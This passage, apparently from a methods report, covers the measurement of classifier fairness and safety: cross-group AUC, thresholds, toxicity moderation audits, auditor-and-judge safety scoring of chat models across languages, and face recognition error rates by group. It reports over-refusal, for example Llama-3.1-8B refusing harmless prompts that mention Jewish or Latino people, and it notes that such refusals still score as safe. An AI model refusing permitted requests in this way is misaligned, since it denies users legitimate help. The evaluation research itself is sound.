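Within each group, C ranks every toxic comment above every benign one, so its AUC is 1.0. D gets one pair in four wrong, so its AUC is 0.75 in both groups. On the pooled data the order reverses. There are 16 pairs of a toxic and a benign comment, of which C gets 12 right and D gets 13:

| Toxic comment from | Benign comment from | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | Group 1 | 1.0 | 0.75 |
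| Group 2 | Group 2 | 1.0 | 0.75 |
| Group 1 | Group 2 | 0 | 0.75 |
| Group 2 | Group 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| All | All | 0.75 | 0.8125 |

C loses because of the third row, which is the BPSN AUC for group 2. Every harmless comment about group 2 scores above every toxic comment about group 1. The consequences of a shared threshold are as follows, with the FPR first in each cell and the TPR second:

| Flag scores above | C, group 1 | C, group 2 | D, group 1 | D, group 2 |
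|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0%, 100% | 100%, 100% | 50%, 100% | 50%, 100% |
| 4 | 0%, 0% | 100%, 100% | 0%, 50% | 50%, 100% |
| 6 | 0%, 0% | 0%, 100% | 0%, 50% | 0%, 50% |

A moderator using C can catch the abuse of group 1 only by also flagging every comment about group 2. A threshold high enough to spare the harmless comments about group 2 misses all abuse of group 1. At the middle threshold, C flags comments based only on which group they mention.

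In the first and last rows, C and D have the same pooled error rates, but C's errors all fall on one group while D's are evenly split. This reversal depends on whether the moderator can use a different threshold for each group. With a threshold of 2 for group 1 and 6 for group 2, C makes no errors, while no pair of thresholds does that for D. Most reversals in earlier sections came from pooled ROC curves that cross, but here D's pooled curve is never below C's. The competition score, which assumes a shared ranking, is higher for D, at 0.80 against 0.44 for C.

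### Pooled AUC as a weighted average

Kallus and Zhou (2019), in *The Fairness of Risk Scores Beyond Classification*, give the general rule behind the example. They call the AUC between one group's positives and another group's negatives the cross-group AUC, or xAUC, and show that the pooled AUC is a weighted average:

pooled AUC = sum over all pairs of groups i and j of (share of toxic comments from i) × (share of benign comments from j) × (AUC of i's toxic against j's benign)

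Because of the weights, a classifier can have a good pooled AUC despite a serious fault. If 2% of benign comments mention a group, those comments appear in only 2% of the pairs. A classifier could rank all of them above every toxic comment and still have a pooled AUC of 0.98.

Kallus and Zhou's main example is COMPAS, a commercial tool that estimates whether a defendant will reoffend. When the news organisation ProPublica reported that COMPAS's error rates differed by race, the tool's developer replied, among other arguments, that the AUC was about the same for Black and white defendants. Kallus and Zhou trained their own risk score on the COMPAS data and found similar AUCs within each group, 0.737 for Black defendants and 0.701 for white defendants.

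White defendants who went on to commit a violent offence had higher risk scores than Black defendants who did not reoffend in only 60.4% of pairs, compared with 81.3% when the groups were exchanged. The score therefore put Black defendants who did not reoffend at a large disadvantage, although the comparison within groups had slightly favoured Black defendants. A second model, trained specifically to rank well, had almost the same gap.

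### Equal AUCs and unequal error rates

A within-group AUC describes an order, while error rates depend on where the scores lie relative to the threshold. Two groups can have the same AUC when one group's scores are all higher, and a shared threshold will then produce more false alarms for that group. (Face-matching systems have comparable gaps, which a later section covers.)

Error rates can differ even when the scores are accurate probabilities. Rearranging the formula for precision from the first section gives

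FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − precision)/precision × TPR

so if precision and TPR are equal in two groups, the one with the higher base rate p must have the higher FPR. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) illustrates the effect with a calibrated score and base rates of 50% and 30%. At a shared threshold of 0.50, the precision was similar, at 73.1% and 68.5%. The FPR was 26.7% in the first group and 9.3% in the second, while the FNR was 28.2% and 52.6%. The gap in FPR did not close at any shared threshold.

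Switching to the area under the precision-recall curve may introduce another difference between groups. McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, compare the two areas by averaging over the scores of positive cases:

1 − area under the ROC curve = average of FPR

1 − area under the precision-recall curve = (1 − p) × average of (FPR / share of all cases flagged)

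The area under the precision-recall curve divides the weight of each mistake by the share of cases flagged at that threshold, so ranking a benign case above a positive one lowers the area ten times as much at a threshold that flags 1% of cases as at one that flags 10%. Cases from groups with more positives tend to have the highest scores, so correcting mistakes within those groups raises the area most. McDermott and colleagues prove that if the score is calibrated for the group with fewer positives, and that group's base rate is low enough, the correction that raises the area most will almost certainly involve only cases from the other group.

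They also simulated two groups with base rates of 5% and 1%, repeatedly choosing the best of 15 random reorderings of the scores. Choosing by the area under the ROC curve (AUC) raised the AUC in both groups, but choosing by the area under the precision-recall curve lowered it in the group with the 1% base rate. On four real datasets, where base rates differed by much less than five to one, the results were mixed and the effect was mild, though it grew with the difference in base rates. In the comments that Borkan and colleagues collected, the base rate for comments about gay or lesbian people is about 3.5 times the rate for all comments. The effect might therefore matter there, but nobody has shown that it does.

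### Recent measurements of moderation services

Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Moderation*, audited five commercial moderation services with queries sent in 2024. One of their datasets, ToxiGen, consists of implicit hate speech and harmless statements about the same groups, many of them written by a language model. For each group they report a pinned AUC, in which half the test comments mention the group and half come from the whole dataset:

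| Service | AUC, all comments | Women | Black people | LGBTQIA+ people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 87.2% | 82% | 87% | 86% |
| Perspective | 82.9% | 90% | 75% | 73% |
| Amazon | 79.2% | 86% | 68% | 69% |

OpenAI's service has the highest AUC overall but the lowest of the three on comments about women. That last comparison is based on only 202 comments, so the reversal is uncertain.

Perspective also has a higher AUC than Amazon's service, but it missed 75.4% of the hateful statements, compared with Amazon's 51.9%. Its false positive rate was 1.2%, compared with Amazon's 7.2%, so its threshold was stricter in practice. These error rates appear to be for a cut-off score of 0.5, which Hartmann and colleagues use when they analyse the same errors.

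Google's text moderation service had the largest gap between groups. Its false positive rate (FPR) on ToxiGen was 39.1% overall. It flagged 385 of 400 statements about Jewish people, half of which were harmless. At most 200 of the flagged statements were hateful, so at least 185 were harmless, an FPR of at least 92.5%.

Differences of this kind can come from the test data as well as the classifier. Wang and Song (2026), in *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, controlled for this with 421 sentence templates that were identical for seven groups except for the group's name. They tested four current language models as hate-speech classifiers, and each model returned a label and a confidence score. They calculated the error rates from the labels, which gives each model a single operating point. All four models had a balanced accuracy above 0.95.

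When sentences differed only in the group they named, Hy4 Preview missed hateful statements about women 8.3 percentage points more often than the average for the other six groups. For DeepSeek Flash, the difference was 4.4 points. In 22 of 30 templates that Hy4 missed for women, its explanation described the statement as personal dislike or as not targeting a group, although it cited protected status when the same sentence named another group. Adding a definition that lists sex as a protected characteristic did not close the gap, and it made Hy4 miss more hate against immigrants, whom the definition leaves out.

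False alarms had a different cause, mainly reclaimed slurs, which the test includes only for some groups. GLM-5.3-Flash wrongly flagged 10.4% of the non-hateful statements about Black people, and 8 of those 13 errors were on reclaimed slurs. The rate for any other group was at most 3.6%. On templates that were identical across groups, the excess for Black people shrank to 3.6 percentage points, with an interval from 0.2 to 7.8. An audit without matched sentences would have overstated how much the group's name alone affects false alarms, but the errors on reclaimed slurs still suppress the speech of people who use those words.

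*Policy Over Purpose* (2026) found that moderation systems varied widely in the share of reclaimed slurs they suppressed, which was as high as 100%. *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (2026) found that Perspective's scores for posts containing slurs agreed better with people's judgements when those people assumed the author was outside the group the slur targets. A classifier given only the text cannot determine whether the author belongs to that group.

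In *How AI Fails* (2025), a toxicity model had a higher false positive rate on African American English than on Standard American English at every threshold except the extremes, so no useful shared threshold would have made the rates equal.

Chat models can make similar errors when they refuse requests. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) reports that Llama-3.1-8B refused 16.3% of harmless prompts that mentioned Jewish people and 11.5% of those that mentioned Latino people. (Refusals also vary by language and type of harm, which the next section takes up.)

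### Should each group have its own threshold?

The argument for separate thresholds is clearest for detector C. A comment about group 2 that scores 5 is harmless, but toxic comments about group 1 score only 3 or 4. A shared threshold wrongly treats these scores as comparable, and separate thresholds correct this. *Group-Aware Threshold Adaptation for Fair Classification* (2021) automates the choice of threshold for each group and derives an upper limit on the difference in FPR between groups that remains when their FNRs are equal.

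The case is weaker when the scores are already accurate probabilities in both groups. In the example with base rates of 50% and 30%, lowering the second group's threshold from 0.50 to 0.30 makes the error rates nearly equal. But it does so by raising that group's FPR from 9.3% to 26.9%, without reducing false alarms in the first group. The second group does benefit from fewer misses, as its FNR falls from 52.6% to 26.6%.

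A moderator would then flag a comment with a 40% chance of being toxic if it concerned one group and leave it up if it concerned the other. Under the odds formula for net benefit, a false alarm counts as much as a correct detection at a threshold of 0.50, but only 43% as much at 0.30. *Fairness in machine learning* (2020) argues that equal false positive rates are not in themselves a measure of fairness, and that fairness gives no reason to change thresholds merely to equalise them. The paper accepts different thresholds where the harm from errors differs between groups. A moderator might claim this for a group whose members already have many harmless posts removed.

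Much of the disagreement therefore depends on whether comments with the same score are toxic equally often in both groups, which an operator can check. If they are not, separate thresholds may simply correct an error in the scores; otherwise, they need a justification based on the harm that errors cause. However, the check relies on annotators' labels, and biased labels could make a faulty score look accurate.

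Separate thresholds for each group are also hard to apply in practice. The operator has to know which group a comment concerns, but many comments mention several groups or refer to one indirectly. The author's dialect and group membership are even harder to determine, and collecting that information may be intrusive. A user who learns that comments mentioning one group get a higher threshold could add such a mention to an abusive comment. Retraining on more balanced data avoids these problems because the classifier needs no group label when it runs, but when Jigsaw did this, it removed only part of the bias.

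Each threshold also needs its own calibration data, as with the separate tool suites in the section on agent alarms. The ToxiGen data in the 2024 audit contained 101 harmless comments about women, which would be enough to certify a false-positive rate of at most 5%, but not one of at most 1%.

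## Safety scores for chat models: auditors, harm categories and languages

Safety scores for chat models rate the text the models write. The scores vary with the type of harm and the language of the request, just as toxicity classifiers' errors on human-written text vary with the groups mentioned in the text. The scores also depend on other models, because developers often use one model to write the test questions and another to grade the answers.

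### From a conversation to a score

*When No Benchmark Exists* (Gautam, Schwall and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual way to score a chat model's safety. An auditor model plays a user and tries to draw unsafe behaviour out of the target, the model under test, often over several turns. A judge model then grades the conversation, and the evaluator averages the grades. Some benchmarks replace the auditor with a fixed list of prompts.

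Their open-source tool, SimpleAudit, is meant for organisations that have to choose a model where no labelled safety benchmark exists, such as a Norwegian public agency. The judge gives each test scenario a grade s from 0 (the most severe failure) to 4. For N scenarios,

safety score = 100 × (s₁ + s₂ + … + s_N) / (4N)

A higher score means a safer model, the opposite of a detector's score. The average can hide severe failures. A model graded 2 in all eight scenarios scores 50, as does one graded 4 in four scenarios and 0 in the other four. So SimpleAudit also reports the critical rate, the share of scenarios graded 0, which is 0% for the first model and 50% for the second.

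The score also varies from run to run. For ordinary models, a single run on one scenario typically scored 8.3 points away from the average of ten runs. The average of nine runs was typically 0.9 points away, and Gautam and colleagues conclude that ten runs are stable to within about one point. This is too optimistic, because the nine runs were among the ten they were compared with. If runs vary independently, a ten-run average is typically about 2.8 points (a third of 8.3) from its long-run value. An average over many scenarios would be more stable.

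### A stronger auditor with a lower AUC

To check that the tool responds to safety, Gautam and colleagues compared ordinary models with "abliterated" copies, which are about equally capable but no longer tend to refuse requests. All the models were versions of Qwen3.5, an open-weight model, with 4 to 122 billion (B) parameters. They ran eight Norwegian scenarios ten times on each model. The AUC here is the chance that a random run of the ordinary model scores as safer than a random run of its abliterated copy.

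| Target | 35B judge, 35B auditor | 35B judge, 122B auditor | 122B judge, 35B auditor | 122B judge, 122B auditor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B | 0.970 | 0.890 | 0.955 | 1.000 |
| 9B | 0.995 | 0.905 | 1.000 | 0.980 |
| 35B | 1.000 | 0.995 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

With the 35B judge, the larger auditor had a lower AUC at every target size, so an evaluator choosing by highest AUC would have picked the smaller one. Gautam and colleagues explain that the larger auditor probes harder and exposes more failures in the ordinary models, which lowers their scores. The abliterated models already score close to zero and can't fall much further, so the two groups overlap more.

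Suppose a mild auditor scores an ordinary model between 60 and 80 and its abliterated copy between 5 and 20. The ranges don't overlap, so the AUC is 1. A harsher auditor might lower the ordinary model's scores to between 15 and 40 and leave the copy's unchanged. The ranges would then overlap and the AUC would fall, even though the second auditor had found more unsafe behaviour.

For this reason they use the AUC only to test whether a given combination of auditor and judge can tell a safe model from an unsafe one. They reject it for choosing between auditors because a low AUC could mean that the auditor asks either poor questions or searching ones.

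The drop in AUC still matters to a buyer. When GPT-5 was the auditor, the ordinary models all scored within a narrow band, which made them hard to tell apart. An auditor that is good at finding failures can therefore be bad at ranking models, and Gautam and colleagues recommend using one whose capability matches that of the targets.

The AUC evidence for this account is weak. Ten runs of each model give 100 pairs, so the drop from 0.970 to 0.890 is equivalent to eight pairs, and the drop from 1.000 to 0.995 to a single tie. The 95% intervals for the smallest target, 0.900 to 1.000 and 0.710 to 1.000, overlap. With the 122B judge, the AUC rose for one target, fell for another and stayed the same for the third. Gautam and colleagues attribute this to a stricter judge that keeps most AUCs near the maximum. Their stronger evidence is that the larger auditor lowered average scores across target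 sizes, for both ordinary and abliterated models.

A harsher auditor also changes what a given score means, because fewer models would meet a buyer's minimum score of 60. Gautam and colleagues therefore support only comparisons between models tested with the same scenarios, auditor, judge and settings.

### Judges with similar totals

Indira Saravanan and Fraser (2026), in *RAG-Safety-Bench*, asked five open-weight models 346 harmful questions, with and without documents from Wikipedia, and had three judges rate the same answers. Overall, Llama Guard 3 flagged 14.1% of the answers as unsafe, ShieldGemma flagged 16.9%, and WildGuard, a guard model from the research institute Allen AI, flagged 19.6%.

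These totals are fairly close, but the judges often flagged different responses. Cohen's kappa measures agreement beyond what chance would produce:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The agreement score was 0.66 for Llama Guard and WildGuard, which researchers usually call substantial, and 0.47 and 0.48 for the two pairs that include ShieldGemma, which they call moderate. For Llama Guard and ShieldGemma, the score's formula implies that both flagged only about 9% of responses and that they disagreed on about 14%.

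The differences were largest in particular categories:

| Category | Llama Guard | ShieldGemma | WildGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud and scams | 14.8% | 0.2% | 16.2% |
| Financial crimes | 17.2% | 0.8% | 23.0% |
| Cyberattacks | 24.0% | 4.2% | 22.2% |
| Assault | 8.2% | 26.0% | 23.0% |
| Chemical weapons | 15.8% | 33.0% | 19.0% |
| Hate speech | 15.5% | 16.5% | 25.0% |

ShieldGemma checks four policies, on dangerous content, harassment, hate speech and sexually explicit material, and none specifically mentions fraud. If an evaluator used ShieldGemma alone, a model's willingness to help with scams could have almost no effect on its score. The choice of judge therefore acts as an unstated set of weights on the harm categories, unlike the explicit error weights in Google's weighted error.

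Indira Saravanan and Fraser used a majority vote of the three judges. This reduces the influence of any one judge, but in a category that ShieldGemma hardly ever flags, a response counts as unsafe only if both other judges flag it. They also found that trends averaged over many responses were broadly the same for each judge, so the disagreement matters less for large differences between models than for exact rates or individual responses.

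To measure the errors that matter most to a regulator, Gautam and colleagues looked at how often a smaller judge gave a low severity or a pass to a case that GPT-5 had rated critical or high. The 4B judge did so in 44% of such cases, and the 35B and 122B judges in about 10%. GPT-5 itself did so in 4% when it graded the same conversations again. This measure is in effect a false negative rate with GPT-5's grades as the reference. They prefer it to rank correlation because a judge can rank models correctly and still underrate severe failures.

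### A reversal when documents are supplied

Many companies connect a chat model to a collection of documents, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. A safety score measured without documents may not apply to such a system. Indira Saravanan and Fraser counted how often each model gave the correct answer to a harmful question, with another model checking the answers:

| Model | No documents | A document contains the answer | Unrelated documents |
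|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 25.7% | 74.9% | 2.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 15.9% | 82.9% | 2.3% |

Qwen looks safer than Gemma when given no documents, but less safe when a document contains the answer. With 346 questions in each setting, both differences are larger than chance would usually produce, although the researchers ran the benchmark only once.

Both models' good results in the last column partly reflect a lack of information. Given unrelated documents, the models often declined because they could not find the answer, not because the request was harmful. A judge that returns only "safe" or "unsafe" counts both kinds of refusal as safe.

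### An average over ten kinds of harm

In many safety evaluations, scores differ most between types of harm. Contreras (2026), in *Policy-Grounded Safety Evaluation of 20 Large Language Models*, tested 20 commercial models in ten harm categories. Contreras works at Aymara, which sells the tool that wrote the prompts and graded the answers. A human rater checked 226 responses and agreed with the tool's grades on 93% of them. The tests ran in May and June 2025, so the models are more than a year old.

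The models' average shares of safe answers ranged from 52.4% for Cohere's Command R to 86.2% for Anthropic's Claude Haiku 3.5. The category averages ranged much more widely, from 95.7% for misinformation to 24.3% for privacy and impersonation. No model gave safe answers to more than 45.5% of the prompts about privacy and impersonation, even though the six best models all had overall averages above 83%.

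Part of this weakness comes from how Contreras defined the category. The policy forbids content falsely attributed to real people, so a model fails if it writes song lyrics and presents them as a leak from Adele's next album. Contreras acknowledges that developers may regard such requests as creative or satirical. An operator who shared that view would give this category little weight.

A category that is hard for every model lowers all the averages but does not necessarily change the models' order. As with dominance for ROC curves, a model that is at least as safe as another in every category has at least as high an average whatever the weights. The order of two models can depend on the weights only if each is safer than the other in some category.

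The published scores contain such a pair:

| Model | Average over ten categories | Lowest category |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86.0% | 31.8% |
| Grok 3 | 68.7% | 40.9% |

Grok 3 scored at least 40.9% in every category, while Sonnet 4 scored 31.8% in one, probably privacy and impersonation, so their order reverses there. That category had 22 prompts after Contreras removed ambiguous ones, and the two scores correspond to 9 safe answers for Grok 3 and 7 for Sonnet 4. Chance could easily produce a difference of two answers, so this result is not enough to conclude that Grok 3 is safer in that category.

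The reversal also has little effect on the choice between the two models. If Grok 3 scored exactly 40.9% in that category, the averages over the other nine are 92.0% for Sonnet 4 and 71.8% for Grok 3. An operator would have to give that category about 69% of the total weight for Grok 3 to come out ahead.

Even the larger differences between averages are uncertain. An overall test found that the models differed (p = 0.04), but a follow-up test that corrects for comparing all 190 pairs found no significant difference between any two models. The best and worst models are 33.8 points apart, or about three standard errors, which is too small a gap to be significant in the follow-up test. The first two models, Haiku 3.5 and Sonnet 4, are only 0.2 points apart, so their order isn't meaningful.

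However, the follow-up test was weaker than it could have been because it treated each model's ten category scores as separate random observations, so the large differences between categories counted as noise. Every model answered the same prompts, so a paired analysis, like those for detectors in the section on agent alarms, would have removed much of this noise. A lack of significant differences in this test is therefore not evidence that the models are equally safe.

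The Norwegian comparison by Gautam and colleagues shows a smaller reversal. They tested Borealis, a Norwegian model, against Google's Gemma 3 at four sizes on 36 scenarios. Borealis had the higher average at every size, by 0.8 to 14.2 points, and a lower overall critical rate. In the language category, though, its critical rate was 2.5 to 3.8 points higher than Gemma's at three of the four sizes. If the category had eight scenarios, that would be a difference of two or three conversations out of 80. The absolute scores matter more to a buyer. Even the best candidate, the largest Borealis, averaged only 43.7 out of 100 and had severe failures in 15.3% of its conversations, and a ranking would have put it first without showing either figure.

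Evaluators also have to decide which qualities to include in the average. Petri, an auditing tool from Anthropic, scores conversations on 38 dimensions and leaves users to choose which ones to use and how to weight them. Gautam and colleagues found that the "concerning" dimension separated ordinary from abliterated models with an AUC above 0.99, while others measured capability or activity instead of safety. An average over all 38 would therefore combine safety with capability and activity.

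### AILuminate's grades

AILuminate, a benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons, reports a grade instead of a percentage. Version 1.0 covers twelve categories of hazard, and a specialised set of judge models decides whether each response breaks the rules. MLCommons then grades a system in each category and overall, mostly by comparing its share of violating responses with that of a reference system built from open models:

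| Grade | Share of violating responses |
|---|---|
| Excellent | Below 0.1% |
| Very Good | Less than half the reference's share |
| Good | 0.5 to 1.5 times the reference's share |
| Fair | 1.5 to 3 times the reference's share |
| Poor | More than 3 times the reference's share |

This scale has two advantages over Contreras's averages. A small difference, such as the 0.2 points between Haiku 3.5 and Sonnet 4, usually doesn't change the grade. The scale also compares each category with a reference, which accounts for some categories being harder than others, so a low score shared by every model doesn't automatically produce a low grade.

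But grades depend on thresholds for the violation rate, so a small difference near a boundary can still change the grade. In a category with 1,000 prompts, a single violation would move a system out of the top grade, Excellent, by raising its rate from zero to exactly 0.1%.

An overall grade may also not reveal a weak category, depending on how the evaluator combines the categories. Suppose the reference violates the rules in 2% of cases in each of twelve equally large categories. A system with violation rates of 0.5% in eleven categories and 12% in the twelfth has a pooled rate of about 1.5%, or 0.73 times the reference's. On the scale, it would be Good overall but Poor in the twelfth category, where its rate is six times the reference's. A system with a rate of 2% in every category would also be Good overall. If the overall grade were instead the lowest category grade, the first system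 would be Poor and the second still Good. If the evaluator also publishes the category grades, a buyer can tell the two systems apart under either rule.

### When English is the least safe language

Most safety benchmarks are in English, and earlier studies found that models were less safe in languages with little training data, such as Swahili or Javanese. In *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested this on 315 harmful prompts in ten languages. They ran 16 commercial models under up to four sampling settings each, for 61 configurations, and collected ten answers to every prompt.

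English was the least safe language for 22 of the 61 configurations. These were all 16 configurations of xAI's Grok, all four of DeepSeek and two of the five of Claude. GPT models often did worst in Swahili or Javanese, as expected. Configurations of the same model are not independent evidence, but counting each model once gives a similar proportion, 6 of 16 models.

Grok models without step-by-step reasoning gave unsafe answers to 35.4% of prompts in English and 18.8% in Bengali. For Grok's reasoning models, the rates were 10.0% and 6.8%. An English-only test would have overstated how often Grok fails in other languages and understated how often many GPT models do.

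Averaging over models is also misleading. When all 61 configurations were pooled, English had the highest share of unsafe answers of the ten languages, mostly because of Grok. In 39 of the configurations, another language was the least safe.

Grok's unsafe rate was higher in English than in three languages with less training data, and failure to understand those languages explains little of the difference. A model that doesn't understand a request can't help with it, so its answer would count as safe. Zhang and colleagues checked Grok's answers in all four languages and found that about 2% showed incomprehension, with the highest share, about 4%, in Javanese. Excluding these answers changed the unsafe rates by less than one percentage point, and the English rate remained at least six points higher than the others.

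The pattern also appeared on XSafety, another multilingual benchmark, where English was the least safe language for 22 of 53 configurations. These 22 partly differed from the configurations on the first benchmark, with eight more from GPT and eight fewer from Grok. English therefore isn't always the safest language on either benchmark, but which models this applies to depends partly on the prompts.

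### Separating the model, the prompt and the language

An average unsafe rate cannot show whether a failure comes from the model, the request or the translation. Zhang and colleagues separate these with item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates the ability of students and the difficulty of questions together. Like METR's time horizons, it uses a logistic curve:

chance of a safe answer = 1 / (1 + e^(−αd))

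d = (model's safety + its adjustment for the language) − (prompt's difficulty + language's difficulty + extra difficulty of this prompt in this language)

Here α measures how sharply a prompt separates safer models from less safe ones. Ranking configurations by estimated safety instead of by overall unsafe rate moved 43% of them by at least ten places, although both rankings used the same answers.

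The last term in the formula helps to find faulty translations. The largest values belonged to a question about how to hot-wire a car. The Bengali version asked how to warm one, and models gave answers counted as safe only 43% of the time. A Chinese version of a question about drugging someone's drink asked how to drink it secretly. Native speakers checked 945 translations and found noticeable problems or worse in 11%. Such errors explain some of the extreme cases, but translation quality accounted for only about 1% of the overall variation in this term.

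The original English prompts also have problems. GPT-5.2 rated 45 of the 315 as harmless or open to a harmless reading, including one about how to prevent credit card fraud. A model gets a safer score for refusing to answer that question, even though the refusal is unhelpful.

The judge's reliability varied by language, with agreement among three judge models, measured by a version of kappa for several judges, at 0.80 in Korean and 0.66 in Javanese. Replacing GPT-5.2 with Claude 4.5 Sonnet as the judge raised the measured unsafe rate of one GPT-4o mini configuration from 6.6% to 9.7% and that of a Grok configuration from 28.8% to 32.7%. The models' ranking stayed the same, but an operator with an 8% limit would have rejected the GPT-4o mini configuration after the change of judge.

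Zhang and colleagues also make the best case for a single safety score. Their statistical analysis of the answers found one dominant factor across all 18 harm categories, meaning that models that refuse one kind of harmful request tend to refuse the others. An average is therefore a reasonable summary of a model's general tendency to refuse. The evidence was weaker on XSafety, where the first factor was 3.3 times as strong as the second, compared with 7.4 times on the main benchmark. The researchers had set a ratio of 3 as the minimum for using a single scale. The categories still differed in difficulty, and the hardest ones were only moderately consistent across the 61 configurations.

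### Joint tests by national institutes

Few developers can have native speakers check answers in many languages, and several governments have pooled this work. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026) reports a joint exercise by the network of public AI testing bodies formerly called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. The participants came from Singapore, Japan, Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Kenya, South Korea and the United Kingdom.

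The report has a separate chapter for each of nine languages: Cantonese, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin Chinese and Telugu. It also treats the effectiveness of safeguards, the quality of refusals and the reliability of the evaluator separately. A single average would combine cases where the model answers a harmful request in Telugu, which call for a safer model, with cases where the judge misreads a Telugu refusal, which call for a better judge.

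The network later used a similar method to test AI agents for leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cyberattacks. For *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026), the participants translated English test data into eight languages by hand and by machine, and native speakers checked the translations. They used two judge models and had people check the judges' decisions. They also translated the judges' instructions into the language of each task to see whether this changed the judges' reasoning.

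## Face recognition: results by threshold and demographic group

Face recognition has the longest public record of errors reported both at a fixed threshold and by demographic group. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has compared commercial algorithms for more than two decades. In Britain, the officials who set the threshold for a police database received results from tests of it, and their decisions are now partly public.

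### How NIST reports misses

A face recognition algorithm gives a pair of photographs a similarity score and declares a match if the score exceeds a threshold. Verification compares two photographs, as at a passport gate. Its false positive rate is the false match rate, the share of pairs showing different people that the algorithm matches. Identification searches a database for one face. Its false positive rate, here called the false identification rate, is the share of searches for people outside the database that return a match.

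NIST sets each algorithm's threshold to produce the same false positive rate and then compares miss rates. According to The Conversation's *Facial recognition technology used by police is now very accurate*, the top 16 algorithms on NIST's leaderboard in early 2026 all had miss rates below 1% at a false positive rate of 0.3%.

A threshold for one algorithm doesn't carry over to another. Essex Police said it would set its live cameras "at 0.6 or above" to treat groups equally, but Biometric Update's *Evaluations of Corsight live facial recognition follow Essex Police pause* reports that this figure came from tests of a different company's algorithm. The system in Essex runs at a threshold of 55.

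Which algorithm leads can still depend on the false positive rate that NIST fixes, because ROC curves can cross. It can also depend on the type of photograph, and NIST tests police mugshots, visa photographs and images from border cameras separately. Another NIST measure, which uses no threshold, is how often the right person comes first in the list of candidates. This suits an investigator who will look at every list, but it leaves out searches for people who are not in the database, so an algorithm could do very well on it while giving high scores to many strangers.

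### False matches by sex, age and region of birth

NIST began publishing results by demographic group in December 2019, after Joy Buolamwini's Gender Shades project found large differences between groups in software that guesses a person's sex from a photograph. NIST tested nearly 200 algorithms on more than 18 million photographs. It applied one threshold to everybody and tabulated false matches by sex, age and region of birth.

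False positive rates often differed between groups by a factor of 10 to more than 100, while miss rates usually differed by a factor of less than 3. False positive rates were generally higher for women than for men, and higher for people from East Asia and from West and East Africa than for people from Eastern Europe. Several algorithms from Chinese developers reversed part of this order, with low false positive rates on East Asian faces. An algorithm with worse overall results might therefore be the better choice for an airport that serves many East Asian travellers.

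NIST still tabulates false matches in this way for new algorithms. The fault resembles the one in the toxicity classifiers, where all of one group's scores were too high. A cross-group AUC would also detect it, but an operator can use the false match rate at a shared threshold to estimate the number of wrong matches.

### The test of the British police database

The Police National Database holds about 19 million photographs of people taken in police custody. According to the *Summary* (2025) from the Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, police run about 25,000 face searches on it each month, usually with images from security cameras, phones or social media. The Home Office commissioned the country's measurement institute to test the search algorithm, which is made by Cognitec, and published the results on 4 December 2025.

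The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) describes the test. Researchers photographed 401 volunteers, mostly actors, extras and police cadets, and searched for them among about 180,000 custody photographs, divided equally by sex and among Asian, Black and white people. In 3,513 searches the volunteer was in the database, and in 3,914 the volunteer was not. With no threshold, the right person came first in 3,510 of the 3,513 searches. The table gives the false identification rate and then the miss rate at each threshold:

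| Threshold | White | Asian | Black | All subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 11.6%, 0.3% | 43.7%, 0.0% | 51.0%, 0.2% | 32.6%, 0.2% |
| 0.75 | 2.4%, 0.9% | 18.6%, 0.0% | 23.7%, 0.5% | 13.1%, 0.5% |
| 0.80 | 0.04%, 1.3% | 4.0%, 0.6% | 5.5%, 0.8% | 2.7%, 1.0% |
| 0.85 | 0.0%, 3.1% | 0.2%, 0.8% | 0.6%, 3.2% | 0.2%, 2.6% |
| 0.90 | 0.0%, 8.7% | 0.0%, 2.1% | 0.0%, 13.1% | 0.0%, 8.1% |

Raising the threshold from 0.70 to 0.80 reduces the difference in false identification rates between Black and white subjects from 39 percentage points to about 5.5, but increases the ratio of the two rates from about 4 to more than 100. The difference matters more to people who are wrongly identified, because it determines how many extra false identifications there are.

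The false positive rate for Black subjects is an average of very different rates for women and men. At a threshold of 0.80, it was 9.9% for Black women and 0.4% for Black men. Press reports said that the system produced false positives for Black women almost 100 times as often as for white women, whose rate was 0.1%. The gap is far larger than chance would explain, but the ratio is imprecise because the standard error for white women is as large as their rate, as it would be if all their false positives came from a single search or person. One more such case would have roughly halved the ratio.

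A high threshold removes the false identifications but creates a gap in misses between groups. At 0.90, the system missed 13.1% of Black subjects, 8.7% of white subjects and 2.1% of Asian subjects. At 0.80, it missed Black subjects slightly less often than white subjects. The difference between Black and white subjects at 0.90 (p = 0.033) would not be significant after a standard correction for comparing three groups, which the National Physical Laboratory did not apply. The differences in false identifications between white subjects and the other two groups (p < 0.001) would still be significant.

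The group with the worst results can also change with the algorithm. At a threshold of 0.90, Cognitec's algorithm found 83.0% of Black men and 90.5% of white men. In the laboratory's test of the Corsight algorithm that Essex uses, the rates were 94% for Black men and 86% for white men. However, that test simulated live cameras, and its differences between groups were not significant.

### From the test to real searches

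At a threshold of 0.90, none of the 60 Black women in the test set off a false identification, but the true share of Black women who would could still be about 5%. More photographs of the same women would not reduce this uncertainty much, for the same reason that ten attempts at one agent task count as one unit.

The real database is also about 100 times as large as the one in the test, and each stored photograph is another chance of a false match. By the formula for repeated alarms, a false identification rate of 0.2% on 180,000 photographs would become about 19% on 19 million if the comparisons were independent. The true figure is probably lower, because many people have several photographs in the database. But larger databases clearly produce more false identifications. In the Corsight test, a list ten times as long produced about ten times as many.

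Image quality also matters. The volunteers' photographs were mostly sharp and well posed, and the National Physical Laboratory notes that poorer images may require a different threshold. In the laboratory's test, Corsight's system found 89% of the people it should have found. In a University of Cambridge experiment with paid actors at the Essex cameras, the figure was 50.7% at the same threshold.

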